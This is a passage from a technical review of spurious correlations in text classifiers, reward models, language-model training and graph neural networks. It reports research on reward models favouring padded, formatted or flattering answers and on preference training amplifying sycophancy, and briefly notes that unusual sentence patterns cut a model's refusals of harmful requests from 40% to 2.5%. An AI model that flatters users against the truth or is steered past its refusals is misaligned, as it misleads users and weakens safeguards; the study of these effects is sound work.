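On MultiNLI, the first two steps produced ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither network relied on the pattern in which one sentence contained "always" or "every" and the other "never" or "no", even though it multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the data.

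On two sentiment datasets, none of the 13 patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test passed step 4. They take this as a sign that the check works, because sentiment words are central to the task. But an edit that removes "wonderful" and keeps the review positive has to express the praise in other words. The result therefore shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words, but not whether it relies too heavily on sentiment words in general.

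Of the correction methods, a version of the product of experts with extra weights for rare groups did best on HANS, raising BERT from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa from 74.5% to 78.6%. The gain for BERT is less impressive given that Clark and colleagues reached 62.4% with standard training alone. HANS scores evidently depend a great deal on the training run, and the corrected BERT still varied by more than four points between runs.

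Last-layer retraining did no better than standard training on natural language inference. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to the syntactic patterns being spread across three labels, which a new last layer on a frozen network cannot reweight. On toxic comments, last-layer retraining was the best method and matched the worst-group accuracy that Kirichenko and colleagues had reached with human group labels. How well a set of patterns worked also depended on the method. With last-layer retraining, Ravuru and Srivastava's patterns gave 71.8% worst-group accuracy on toxic comments, compared with 68.2% for a list of single words that had passed the same statistical test. With the product of experts, their patterns gave 66.0%, compared with 69.3% for an unfiltered list of single words.

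The procedure can only find clues that can be expressed in a short piece of code, which excludes topic and style. When patterns occur together, it removes them in a single edit, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each pattern contributes.

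## Correcting language models and reward models

Unlike a text classifier, which picks one of a few labels, a language model that writes answers rarely has a single correct output to learn from, so developers train it in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next word in a huge text collection, and supervised fine-tuning then trains it on instructions paired with good responses. In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt, and the language model learns to write the kind of answer they prefer. Preferred answers may also tend to be longer, better formatted or more flattering, and the model can learn those properties instead of quality.

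### How a reward model learns from pairs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins by fitting a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score r. The usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which researchers also use to learn rewards for robots:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns the difference in scores into the probability that the first answer is preferred. A reward model is therefore a classifier of answer pairs, and any feature that differs between the two answers can help it predict which one is preferred.

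Suppose the preferred answers in three pairs have 120, 300 and 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the rejected ones have 80, 200 and 90. A reward of 0.05 × length gives reward differences of 2, 5 and 3, so the average loss is 0.06, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores all answers equally. A reward model can therefore fit these pairs almost perfectly using length alone.

The correlation between length and preference is weaker in real data but still predictive. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used human-rated conversations in which people preferred the longer answer in 66% of test pairs. Always choosing the longer answer would thus be right 66% of the time, and a standard reward model was right only 70.1% of the time. Its accuracy was 86.8% on pairs where people preferred the longer answer and 39.3% on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. If we treat these as two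 groups, worst-group accuracy is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### How training amplifies a bias

The language model then trains to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. The objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities have changed. In the ideal solution, for each prompt,

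new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time. If the reward for agreeing is 1 point higher than for correcting the user, and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e² = 7.4, so the model agrees 65% of the time. If the starting model rarely agrees, the same reward difference has little effect, raising a rate of 0.1% to only 0.7%.

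Sycophancy is agreeing with users regardless of the truth. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases sycophancy on a prompt exactly when the average of exp(reward / β) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. When optimisation is weak (large β), this means that agreeing answers have the higher average reward. A few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to increase sycophancy when optimisation is strong (small β).

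One experiment measured how often rewards favour agreement, using 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions that included a user's mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. In a second experiment, a language model wrote N answers to each prompt, and the one with the highest reward was kept. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

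Preference training is probably not the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each training stage, measuring how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, echoes a user's opinions, or protects a user's self-image when giving advice. After supervised fine-tuning, every score was already at least 92% of its value after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

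These findings are compatible with the theory. If the reward favours agreement on a third of prompts and correction on the rest, training can increase sycophancy on some prompts and reduce it on others, with little overall change. The three models also learned directly from preference pairs, without the separate reward model that RLHF uses. Earlier training had mixed effects, as supervised fine-tuning raised the advice scores from 41–53% to 75–84% but made all three models less likely to abandon a correct answer.

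### Length, format and flattery in recent reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. To measure length bias, the study compared incorrect answers to school mathematics problems (184 words on average) with concise correct answers (171 words) and padded correct answers (477 words). An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether it was concise or padded.

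The accuracy of all five reward models depended on whether the correct answer was concise or padded. The oldest, based on the DeBERTa network, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually preferred a padded correct answer to an incorrect one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

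To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's message. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion, so if it favored a wrong suggestion, the reason could not simply be that it failed to identify the correct answer on its own.

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
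| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The three models with 8 billion parameters range from 24% to 58% in the first column, so size alone does not determine the bias.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, such as length, list formatting or flattery, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Both versions therefore contained traces of rewriting and differed mainly in the chosen feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

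Four reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They conflicted more than 50% of the time on vague answers and on jargon, but only about 15% of the time on lists, because people liked lists too. Developers therefore have less reason to correct a preference for lists than a preference for jargon, unless they have reasons to overrule the raters.

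The training data contained milder versions of these preferences. When only one of two answers had a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Acting as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts even simpler format cues, such as paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold text. It adjusts for such cues when the reward model scores an answer.

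### Separating length from quality

The simplest length-controlled objective subtracts a penalty from the reward:

corrected reward = reward − α × number of tokens

Here α is a constant that the developer has to tune. ODIN instead tries to remove length from the reward model itself:

1. Give the reward model two outputs, or heads, that share the same features: r_Q for quality and r_L for length.
2. Fit the sum r_Q + r_L to the human preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss.
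3. Add the term |correlation of r_Q with length| − correlation of r_L with length. This pushes the first correlation towards zero and the second towards one.
4. Add a penalty on the overlap between the two heads' weights, and normalise the weights so that the model cannot avoid the penalties by setting r_Q to zero.
5. Discard r_L and train the language model on r_Q alone.

In the second step, r_L can fit the part of the preferences that length explains, so training puts less pressure on r_Q to learn it. This resembles the product of experts in the previous section, with r_L as the bias-only model, except that r_L and r_Q train together.

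In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ODIN lowered the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer rose from 39.3% to 45.4%. Chen and colleagues then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on each reward. At equal answer lengths, GPT-4 rated answers from the model trained with ODIN higher than those from the model trained with a length penalty, and eight student raters also preferred them.

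However, the near-zero correlation overstates the correction. Judging from the accuracies on the two groups, r_Q still chose the longer answer in about 73% of test pairs, compared with 78% for the standard reward model. An unbiased model might also choose the longer answer more than half the time, since longer answers may often have been better. But a correlation computed over answers to many prompts can be near zero even when the model still prefers the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

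*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a published method that recalibrates rewards by length. The method reduced the average correlation between reward and length across prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, after recalibration, the four newest of the five reward models scored shorter answers higher on general questions, and all five scored longer answers higher on mathematics.

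### When a correction shifts the bias

Lamparth and colleagues also tested how a length penalty affects the language model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
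| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, which indicates that the penalty caused the damage. A likely reason is that expressions of doubt make responses longer and reward models give lower scores to responses that contain them. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure".

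Length is also linked to sycophancy. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, and the responses that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, although Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change in sycophancy in their training runs.

Fein and colleagues' correction works inside the reward model. They average its internal activations over padded answers and over concise ones, take the difference as the direction p for length, scaled to length 1, and remove it from every activation h:

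corrected h = h − (p · h) p

This lowered the average size of the correlation between reward and answer length within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04 when each reward model picked the best of 64 answers. The accuracy of the chosen answers on mathematics problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same approach did not work for sycophancy. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other harm, presumably because agreement is often a sign of a good answer.

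Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement only when the user is wrong. They subtract λ from the reward of an agreeing answer, where

λ = β × log(average of exp(reward / β) over agreeing answers / average over correcting answers)

or zero if this is negative. In the earlier example, where agreement earned exactly 1 extra point, λ is 1 and the model would stay at 20% agreement. They prove that this is the smallest change to the trained model that prevents sycophancy from increasing. They did not test it in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement. Training against an imperfect detector could teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses.

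### Counterfactual answer pairs

Counterfactually augmented data, which the previous section described for classifiers, also works with pairs of answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature is marked as worse, and fine-tuned reward models on them. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Performance on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, stayed about the same. This method requires a list of the spurious features.

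Crome, which Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, needs only a list of the qualities that should matter. It has four steps:

1. A language model names qualities relevant to the question, such as factual accuracy or clarity.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The better version wins the resulting pair.
3. Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties, with a target probability of 0.5.
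4. The reward model trains on the original pairs and on those new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

The ties in the third step compensate for imperfect rewrites. A clearer answer may also be longer, so the second step alone could teach the reward model to prefer longer answers. When the two answers are paired with an unrelated question, neither is useful, and the tie shows that the extra length has no value of its own. A reward model might still learn to ignore length only for off-topic answers, which would satisfy the ties but leave the bias in place for on-topic ones.

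Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 points, with gains of up to 13.2 points on safety and 7.2 on reasoning. It also helped the reward model select the best of many answers, which is a harder test because a larger set is more likely to include answers with unusual spurious features.

### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Correcting the reward model does not remove spurious features that the language model learned earlier. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies one such feature, the association between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its subject area. A model that has seen many geography questions of the form "Where is Paris located?" may answer "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning.

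They created such associations by fine-tuning OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 facts, using a separate sentence pattern for each type of fact. The models completed 92 to 94% of the facts correctly with the familiar pattern, but only 40 to 51% with a pattern from another subject. Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the familiar pattern barely changed accuracy, which stayed at 90 to 93%. Larger models were no less dependent on the pattern.

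The evidence that existing models have this weakness is less clear. On a sentiment task, GPT-4o's accuracy with reworded prompts was 69% for familiar patterns and 36% for unfamiliar ones. But Shaib and colleagues did not know what GPT-4o was trained on, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with it. Some of the gap follows from that definition, because prompts similar to ones the model failed on are likely to be harder for it.

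The associations may also affect safety. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when the requests followed a sentence pattern typical of reasoning exercises, which contain no refusals in the training data. Patterns from mathematics had mixed effects and sometimes increased refusals. Shaib and colleagues recommend more varied sentence patterns within each subject but did not test whether this helps.

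### Replacing events with symbols

Language models also learn which events usually go together, and this can interfere with logical reasoning. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) measured the effect on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.5% when the statements matched common sense and 61.3% when swapped events made them implausible. It scored 78.0% when random strings replaced the events. The logic was equally hard in all three versions, so the model must have used its expectations about the events.

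Their correction, CAPT, replaces the events before the model reasons about them:

1. GPT-4o-mini, guided by two or three examples, finds each event in a question and substitutes a placeholder. "Husbands set the alarm" might become "symbol 1 = 1".
2. An automatic check repeats this step until the placeholders are consistent.
3. Each placeholder becomes a random capital letter, drawn afresh for every question.
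4. A smaller model trains on the converted questions, with or without written-out reasoning.
5. New questions go through the same conversion at test time.

Pretraining gives the model no associations with a letter, and because the letters are random, the model can't learn to use any of them as a clue to the answer during fine-tuning. The table shows the accuracy on PrOntoQA of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with written-out reasoning.

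| Training | Common-sense events | Implausible events | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, ordinary | 99.5% | 70.8% | 79.0% |
| 100 examples, CAPT | 87.5% | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| 90% of the data, ordinary | 100.0% | 74.0% | 83.8% |
| 90% of the data, CAPT | 99.5% | 93.0% | 96.8% |

With ordinary training, adding much more data barely improved accuracy on implausible events, because the extra examples all followed common sense. CAPT improved accuracy on implausible events, but with only 100 examples it lowered accuracy on common-sense events by 12 points. On CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect, CAPT gained 7 to 9 points with 100 examples but showed no consistent gain with the full data. GPT-4o-mini had shown little dependence on familiar events in CLadder, so CAPT had less to correct.

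CAPT assumes that the answer depends only on the logical structure. That is true of these puzzles, but a medical question can't be answered without its symptoms and drugs.

### Evidence on large models

The experiments with ODIN, length penalties, direction removal and CAPT all corrected models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether these methods work on the largest current models. Corrections can also introduce new biases. The newer reward models became biased against long answers because of corrections that developers had already put into use.

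Even for small models, there is little evidence that corrections remove a bias rather than replace it with another. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published corrections for preference training. With five, answer quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve had a measured improvement after training or selection, but none of the 30 came with enough information about other biases to show that the correction had not strengthened one of them. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers cannot show this, because the same corrected reward model can improve one language model and harm another.

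Of the methods considered here, changing the prompt produced the clearest gain on a large general-purpose model. When Gui and Ji asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, its accuracy on the implausible logic puzzles rose from 67.0% to 80.3%. Adding worked examples to that prompt lowered accuracy to 73.5%, possibly because the examples introduced new spurious correlations. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently.

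## Correcting graph neural networks

In a graph, edges join the nodes, as bonds join the atoms of a molecule. A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each node, which in a molecule might encode the type of atom. Each layer combines every node's numbers with those of its neighbours, so after three layers a node's numbers depend on everything up to three edges away. To classify a whole graph, the network averages or adds up the numbers of all nodes and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

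Because of this mixing, a spurious feature in one part of a graph soon affects the representations of nodes elsewhere. Many methods therefore select which edges to keep before the main network processes the graph, much as some image methods mask pixels. Selecting edges is harder because, as Shen, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization*, the border between the relevant and irrelevant parts of a graph is often indistinct, whereas the background of a photograph is easy to define. In molecules, the relevant parts of two classes may differ by a single atom or bond.

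### How a spurious subgraph arises

Spurious-Motif is an artificial dataset in which the spurious part of every graph is known. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, generated 18,000 graphs for it, each consisting of a base (a tree, ladder or wheel) and a motif (a cycle, house or crane). The label depends on the motif alone. In the training set, every motif has a usual base:

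share of a motif's graphs that have its usual base = b

share that have each of the other two bases = (1 − b)/2

Suppose the tree is the usual base for houses. At b = 0.9, 90% of the houses have a tree as their base, 5% a ladder and 5% a wheel. A network that predicts the motif from the base alone is then right 90% of the time in training. The test set pairs motifs and bases at random (b = 1/3), so the same network would be right only a third of the time, no better than guessing. Its reliance on the base would also mislead anyone trying to understand its predictions. Explanation methods mark the part of a graph behind a prediction, and *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) notes that they may then mark the base.

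In a molecule, the motif corresponds to a functional group, a small cluster of atoms that gives the molecule a chemical property. *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (Sui, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of −COOH, which makes a molecule acidic. The base corresponds to the scaffold, the framework of rings and connecting chains that carries such groups. If chemists have mostly tested variants of a few promising scaffolds, the scaffold may predict the label in their data but not in a new family of drugs. The assay, the laboratory test that produced a measurement, can cause the same problem.

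Graph size can also cause errors. When a network averages over all nodes, a five-node motif makes up 25% of the average in a 20-node graph but only 5% in a 100-node graph. A classifier trained on small graphs may therefore miss the motif in large ones, even if size never correlated with the label.

A graph's whole structure can also carry less obvious traces of its origin, as an image can carry traces of the scanner that made it. *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* (von Moos, Alain and Rieck, 2026) summarised molecules by structural measurements such as the sum of the distances between all pairs of nodes. It compared pairs of public molecule collections after matching the graphs for the number of nodes, the number of edges and how unevenly the edges were distributed. A simple classifier could still identify which collection a molecule came from 58% to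 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If one collection contained mostly active molecules and the other mostly inactive ones, a network trained on both could use these traces instead of the chemistry to predict activity.

Wu and colleagues distinguish three possible relationships between the core part of a graph (the motif) and the spurious part (the base). The two may be independent. The core part may determine the spurious part, as in Spurious-Motif, where the choice of base depends on the motif. Or both may have a common cause, such as a laboratory that favours certain functional groups and certain scaffolds.

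It also matters whether the core part fully determines the label. In Spurious-Motif it does, so once the motif is known, the base adds no information about the label. If the motif only partly determines the label, the base carries extra information, and even a network that recognises every motif can lower its training loss by also using the base. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) regard this case as harder when nobody knows which environment each graph came from.

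### Discovering Invariant Rationales

Wu and colleagues' method, Discovering Invariant Rationales (DIR), looks for a subgraph that predicts the label equally well whatever surrounds it. They call this subgraph the rationale. Training has five steps:

1. A first graph network computes a list of numbers z for every node. The score of the edge between nodes i and j is σ(zᵢ · zⱼ), which lies between 0 and 1.
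2. DIR keeps a fixed share of the edges, for example the 40% with the highest scores, as the rationale. The other edges form the remainder.
3. It stores the remainders of all training graphs and pairs each rationale with remainders from other graphs. Each pair keeps the label of the graph that supplied the rationale.
4. A second graph network processes the rationale and the remainder separately. One classifier predicts the label from the rationale and another predicts it from the remainder. DIR multiplies the output of the first by σ of the output of the second to get a joint prediction.
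5. For each remainder s, DIR computes the average loss R_s of the joint predictions. It then minimises

   mean of R_s over all remainders + λ × variance of R_s over all remainders

Suppose one predictor has losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 with three different remainders. The mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.13, so the total is 0.63 if λ is 1. A predictor with a loss of 0.55 for every remainder has a higher mean loss but zero variance, so its total is lower, at 0.55.

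The penalty in step 5 is the same as in V-REx, but DIR creates its own environments by exchanging remainders. The classifier for the remainder works like the bias-only models used for text. Its separate loss updates only that classifier, and DIR discards its output at test time. DIR combines only the two parts' predictions, so it never has to build a molecule that could not exist.

The table gives the accuracy on Spurious-Motif. "Balanced" means that the training set had no correlation between motif and base.

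| Method | Balanced | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 43.0% | 39.7% | 38.9% | 33.6% |
| IRM | 42.3% | 41.3% | 40.2% | 35.1% |
| DIR without the variance penalty | 45.9% | 43.8% | 42.7% | 37.1% |
| DIR | 47.0% | 45.5% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

DIR did best at every strength of correlation, but most of its advantage does not come from correcting the correlation. It was 6.3 points ahead of standard training at b = 0.9, and already 4.0 points ahead with balanced data. All the scores are low, even without a correlation, probably because Wu and colleagues included test graphs with much larger bases. The dataset therefore tests robustness to changes in graph size as well as to the spurious correlation.

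DIR also rarely found the right subgraph. At b = 0.9, only 19% of its five highest-scoring edges belonged to the true motif, compared with 13% for a network that weights edges by attention. With balanced data, DIR's share was 26%. The comparison with IRM, V-REx and Group DRO is not very informative, because Wu and colleagues gave these methods random groups instead of real environments. On a set of real molecules that may inhibit HIV, DIR scored 77.1% and standard training 76.2%. Scores for molecules are ranking scores, like those for the medical images, so 50% is chance. DIR also led on graphs made from images and from sentences.

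### CIGA and edge pruning

*Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2022) introduced CIGA, which compares graphs of the same class instead of exchanging their parts. CIGA selects a subgraph of limited size from each graph so that the subgraphs from one class resemble each other as much as possible and predict the label. In Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9, all graphs labelled "house" contain a house but only 90% contain a tree, so the house is what they have most in common.

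CIGA works only if the core part is more uniform within a class than the spurious part. If 20% of the graphs labelled "house" contain some other motif because of labelling errors, while 90% contain a tree, then the tree is the most common element and CIGA would select it.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribtuion Generalization*, argue that picking out the core directly is error-prone when some spurious edges predict the label well. In their tests, three earlier methods, including CIGA, gave low scores to some edges of the true motif and high scores to some edges of the base, which broke the motif apart. Their own method, PrunE, removes the edges that are least useful instead. It trains a selector, which gives every edge a probability p of staying in the graph, and adds two penalties to the classification loss:

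size penalty = (number of edges kept / number of edges in the graph − η)²

alignment penalty = average of |p − ε| over the K% of edges with the lowest scores

Here η is the share of edges to keep, which Yao and colleagues set to 0.5, 0.75 or 0.85 for most datasets, and ε is close to zero. In a graph with 40 edges and η = 0.75, keeping all 40 gives a size penalty of 0.0625 and keeping 30 gives zero, and they multiply this penalty by 10 or 40. The classification loss rises least if the ten discarded edges carry little information about the label. The alignment penalty then pushes the weakest edges further towards removal, but its weight is only 0.01 or 0.001 so that it does not remove useful ones.

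Like last-layer retraining, PrunE assumes that standard training teaches the model to use the core features. It removes the many spurious edges that predict little, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that spurious edges strongly correlated with the label can survive. The user also has to estimate roughly how much of each graph matters in order to set η, and at 0.1 the selector may remove core edges.

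### When no algorithm can find the core

DIR, CIGA and PrunE all try to find the core part without knowing which environment each graph came from. Chen and colleagues prove that this is sometimes impossible. They consider graphs made of a core piece and a spurious piece, where each graph has one of two equally common labels. The core piece indicates the wrong label with probability α, which is the same in every environment, while the spurious piece does so with probability β, which varies between environments.

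Pooling two equally large environments with (α, β) = (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3) gives (0.2, 0.2). The table shows how often each piece indicates the right label.

| Piece that indicates the right label | First environment | Second environment | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72% | 56% | 64% |
| Only the core piece | 8% | 24% | 16% |
| Only the spurious piece | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Neither | 2% | 6% | 4% |

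Someone who knows the environments can easily identify the core piece, because it predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in both, while the spurious piece is right 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. In the pooled data, both pieces are right 80% of the time, and swapping their names changes nothing in the last column. A second possible world, with the roles of the pieces reversed, would therefore produce exactly the same pooled data. An algorithm given only these data must return the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. More data would not help, and neither would guessing the environments first.

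Chen and colleagues also show that exchanging parts can destroy the true signal and leave the spurious one intact. Suppose the environments are (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), which pool to (0.25, 0.15). The spurious piece then matches the label 85% of the time and the core piece 75%, so a network may well mistake the spurious piece for the rationale. If it does, DIR-style augmentation combines each spurious piece with core pieces from random graphs and keeps the label that came with the spurious piece. In the new graphs, the spurious piece still matches the label 85% of the time, but the core piece matches it only half the time, so the augmented data are (0.5, 0.15).

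To rule out such cases, Chen and colleagues introduce two assumptions:

- Variation sufficiency: for every spurious subgraph, at least two training environments differ in how it relates to the label, while the core's relation stays the same.
- Variation consistency: either the core or the spurious part has the stronger correlation with the label throughout the training environments. The example with (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3) breaks this rule, because the spurious piece is stronger in one environment and weaker in the other.

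The first assumption is hard to check. Sui and colleagues warn that a feature may be stable in all the training environments and still change later. They therefore require the selected subgraphs of each class to have a similar structure across environments, since functional groups such as −COOH recur in the same form and accidental features usually don't.

### How GALA uses the assumptions

Chen and colleagues' method, GALA, uses the mistakes of an ordinary network, as Just Train Twice does. Suppose most houses come with a grid and most cycles with a hexagon. GALA works as follows:

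1. Train an assistant network normally. It learns to answer "house" for grids and "cycle" for hexagons.
2. Split the training graphs into those that the assistant classifies correctly and those that it misclassifies. Among the houses, those with a grid are in the first set and those with a hexagon in the second.
3. Train a second network to select subgraphs that are as similar as possible for graphs with the same label but different predictions from the assistant. A house with a grid and a house with a hexagon have only the house in common.
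4. Push apart the subgraphs of graphs that have different labels but the same prediction from the assistant, such as a house with a grid and a cycle with a grid.
5. Train the classifier on the selected subgraphs.

If one set is much smaller than the other, GALA repeats its graphs.

The two assumptions alone do not guarantee success. Suppose that, in the pooled data, piece A is wrong 20% of the time and piece B 10% of the time. The core could be A, with B's error rate varying between 5% and 15% across environments, or it could be B, with A's error rate varying between 15% and 25%. Both cases satisfy both assumptions and produce the same pooled data. Chen and colleagues' theorem therefore also requires that the spurious parts in the two sets share no information once the label is known. Whether this holds depends on what the assistant has learned. Chen and colleagues argue that an assistant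 learns mostly the spurious part when that part is stronger, and both parts when the core is stronger.

They tested this on artificial graphs with three classes. The first column gives the strength of the core and spurious correlations. GREA is a more elaborate method related to DIR, and the oracle is Chen and colleagues' ideal reference model.

| Core / spurious | Standard training | GREA | CIGA | GALA | Oracle |
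|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.6 | 77.3% | 82.9% | 84.0% | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| 0.8 / 0.7 | 75.7% | 82.7% | 83.2% | 83.7% | 85.4% |
| 0.8 / 0.9 | 51.4% | 50.3% | 57.9% | 76.4% | 84.3% |
| 0.7 / 0.9 | 42.7% | 39.0% | 43.6% | 72.5% | 78.4% |

GREA and CIGA did better than standard training when the core had the stronger correlation. When the spurious part was stronger, GREA did worse than standard training, as expected from the argument about swapped parts. CIGA beat standard training by 6.5 points at 0.8 / 0.9 and by 0.9 points at 0.7 / 0.9, but was far below the oracle in both cases. GALA stayed well ahead of GREA, CIGA and standard training. MoleOOD, which infers the environments, did worse than standard training in all four cases.

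The gains on real molecules were much smaller. DrugOOD tests how well models predict how strongly a candidate drug acts on its target when the test molecules have new scaffolds, come from new assays or differ in size from the training molecules. On six of its datasets, GALA scored an average of 2.2 points higher than standard training, while the oracle scored 16.8 points higher than standard training, so GALA closed about an eighth of the gap. Either the spurious parts of real molecules do not fit the assumptions well, or much of the gap has other causes, such as functional groups that were rare in training.

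### What the GOOD benchmark measures

*GOOD* (2022) is a benchmark with six datasets for classifying or scoring whole graphs and five for individual nodes. It separates covariate shifts, where the inputs change between training and test data but their relation to the label does not, from concept shifts, where that relation changes. In one example of a concept shift, a base that accompanies houses in the training data accompanies cycles in the test data.

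GOOD-Motif uses the same kind of graph as Spurious-Motif. According to *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024), the training graphs in GOOD-Motif's covariate split have wheels, trees and ladders as bases, the validation graphs have stars and the test graphs have paths. Another split changes the graph size, from 6–45 nodes in training to 68–155 in the test. GOOD-HIV contains real molecules, split by scaffold or size.

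Shen and colleagues compared 17 methods on GOOD and DrugOOD. The table gives some of their results, using accuracy for GOOD-Motif and the ranking score for the molecules. EC50 is one of DrugOOD's measures of drug strength.

| Method | Motif, new base | Motif, larger graphs | HIV, new scaffolds | HIV, other sizes | EC50, new assays | EC50, new scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.9% | 46.6% | 69.6% | 59.2% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
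| DIR | 64.4% | 43.1% | 68.4% | 57.7% | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| CIGA | 67.8% | 51.9% | 69.4% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 67.3% |
| GALA | 73.0% | 60.8% | 71.2% | 65.3% | 77.2% | 67.0% |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 76.2% | 58.4% | 74.7% | 66.8% | 78.1% | 68.9% |

On artificial graphs with a new base, DIR and CIGA improved on standard training by 3.5 and 6.9 points. On HIV molecules with new scaffolds, both scored slightly below standard training. IRM, a general method, scored 64.9% on the artificial graphs, so an advantage like DIR's does not require a graph-specific method. GALA did better than DIR and CIGA in most columns, but scored below standard training on three of the DrugOOD splits not shown here.

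Shen and colleagues' own method places each graph's representation on a sphere, represents each class by several typical points and trains the network to move graphs towards the points of their own class and away from the others. It does not model environments. When they used only one point per class, the score on new HIV scaffolds fell from 74.7% to 62.1%, well below the score from standard training. Much of the gain may therefore come from separating the classes better rather than from ignoring spurious subgraphs.

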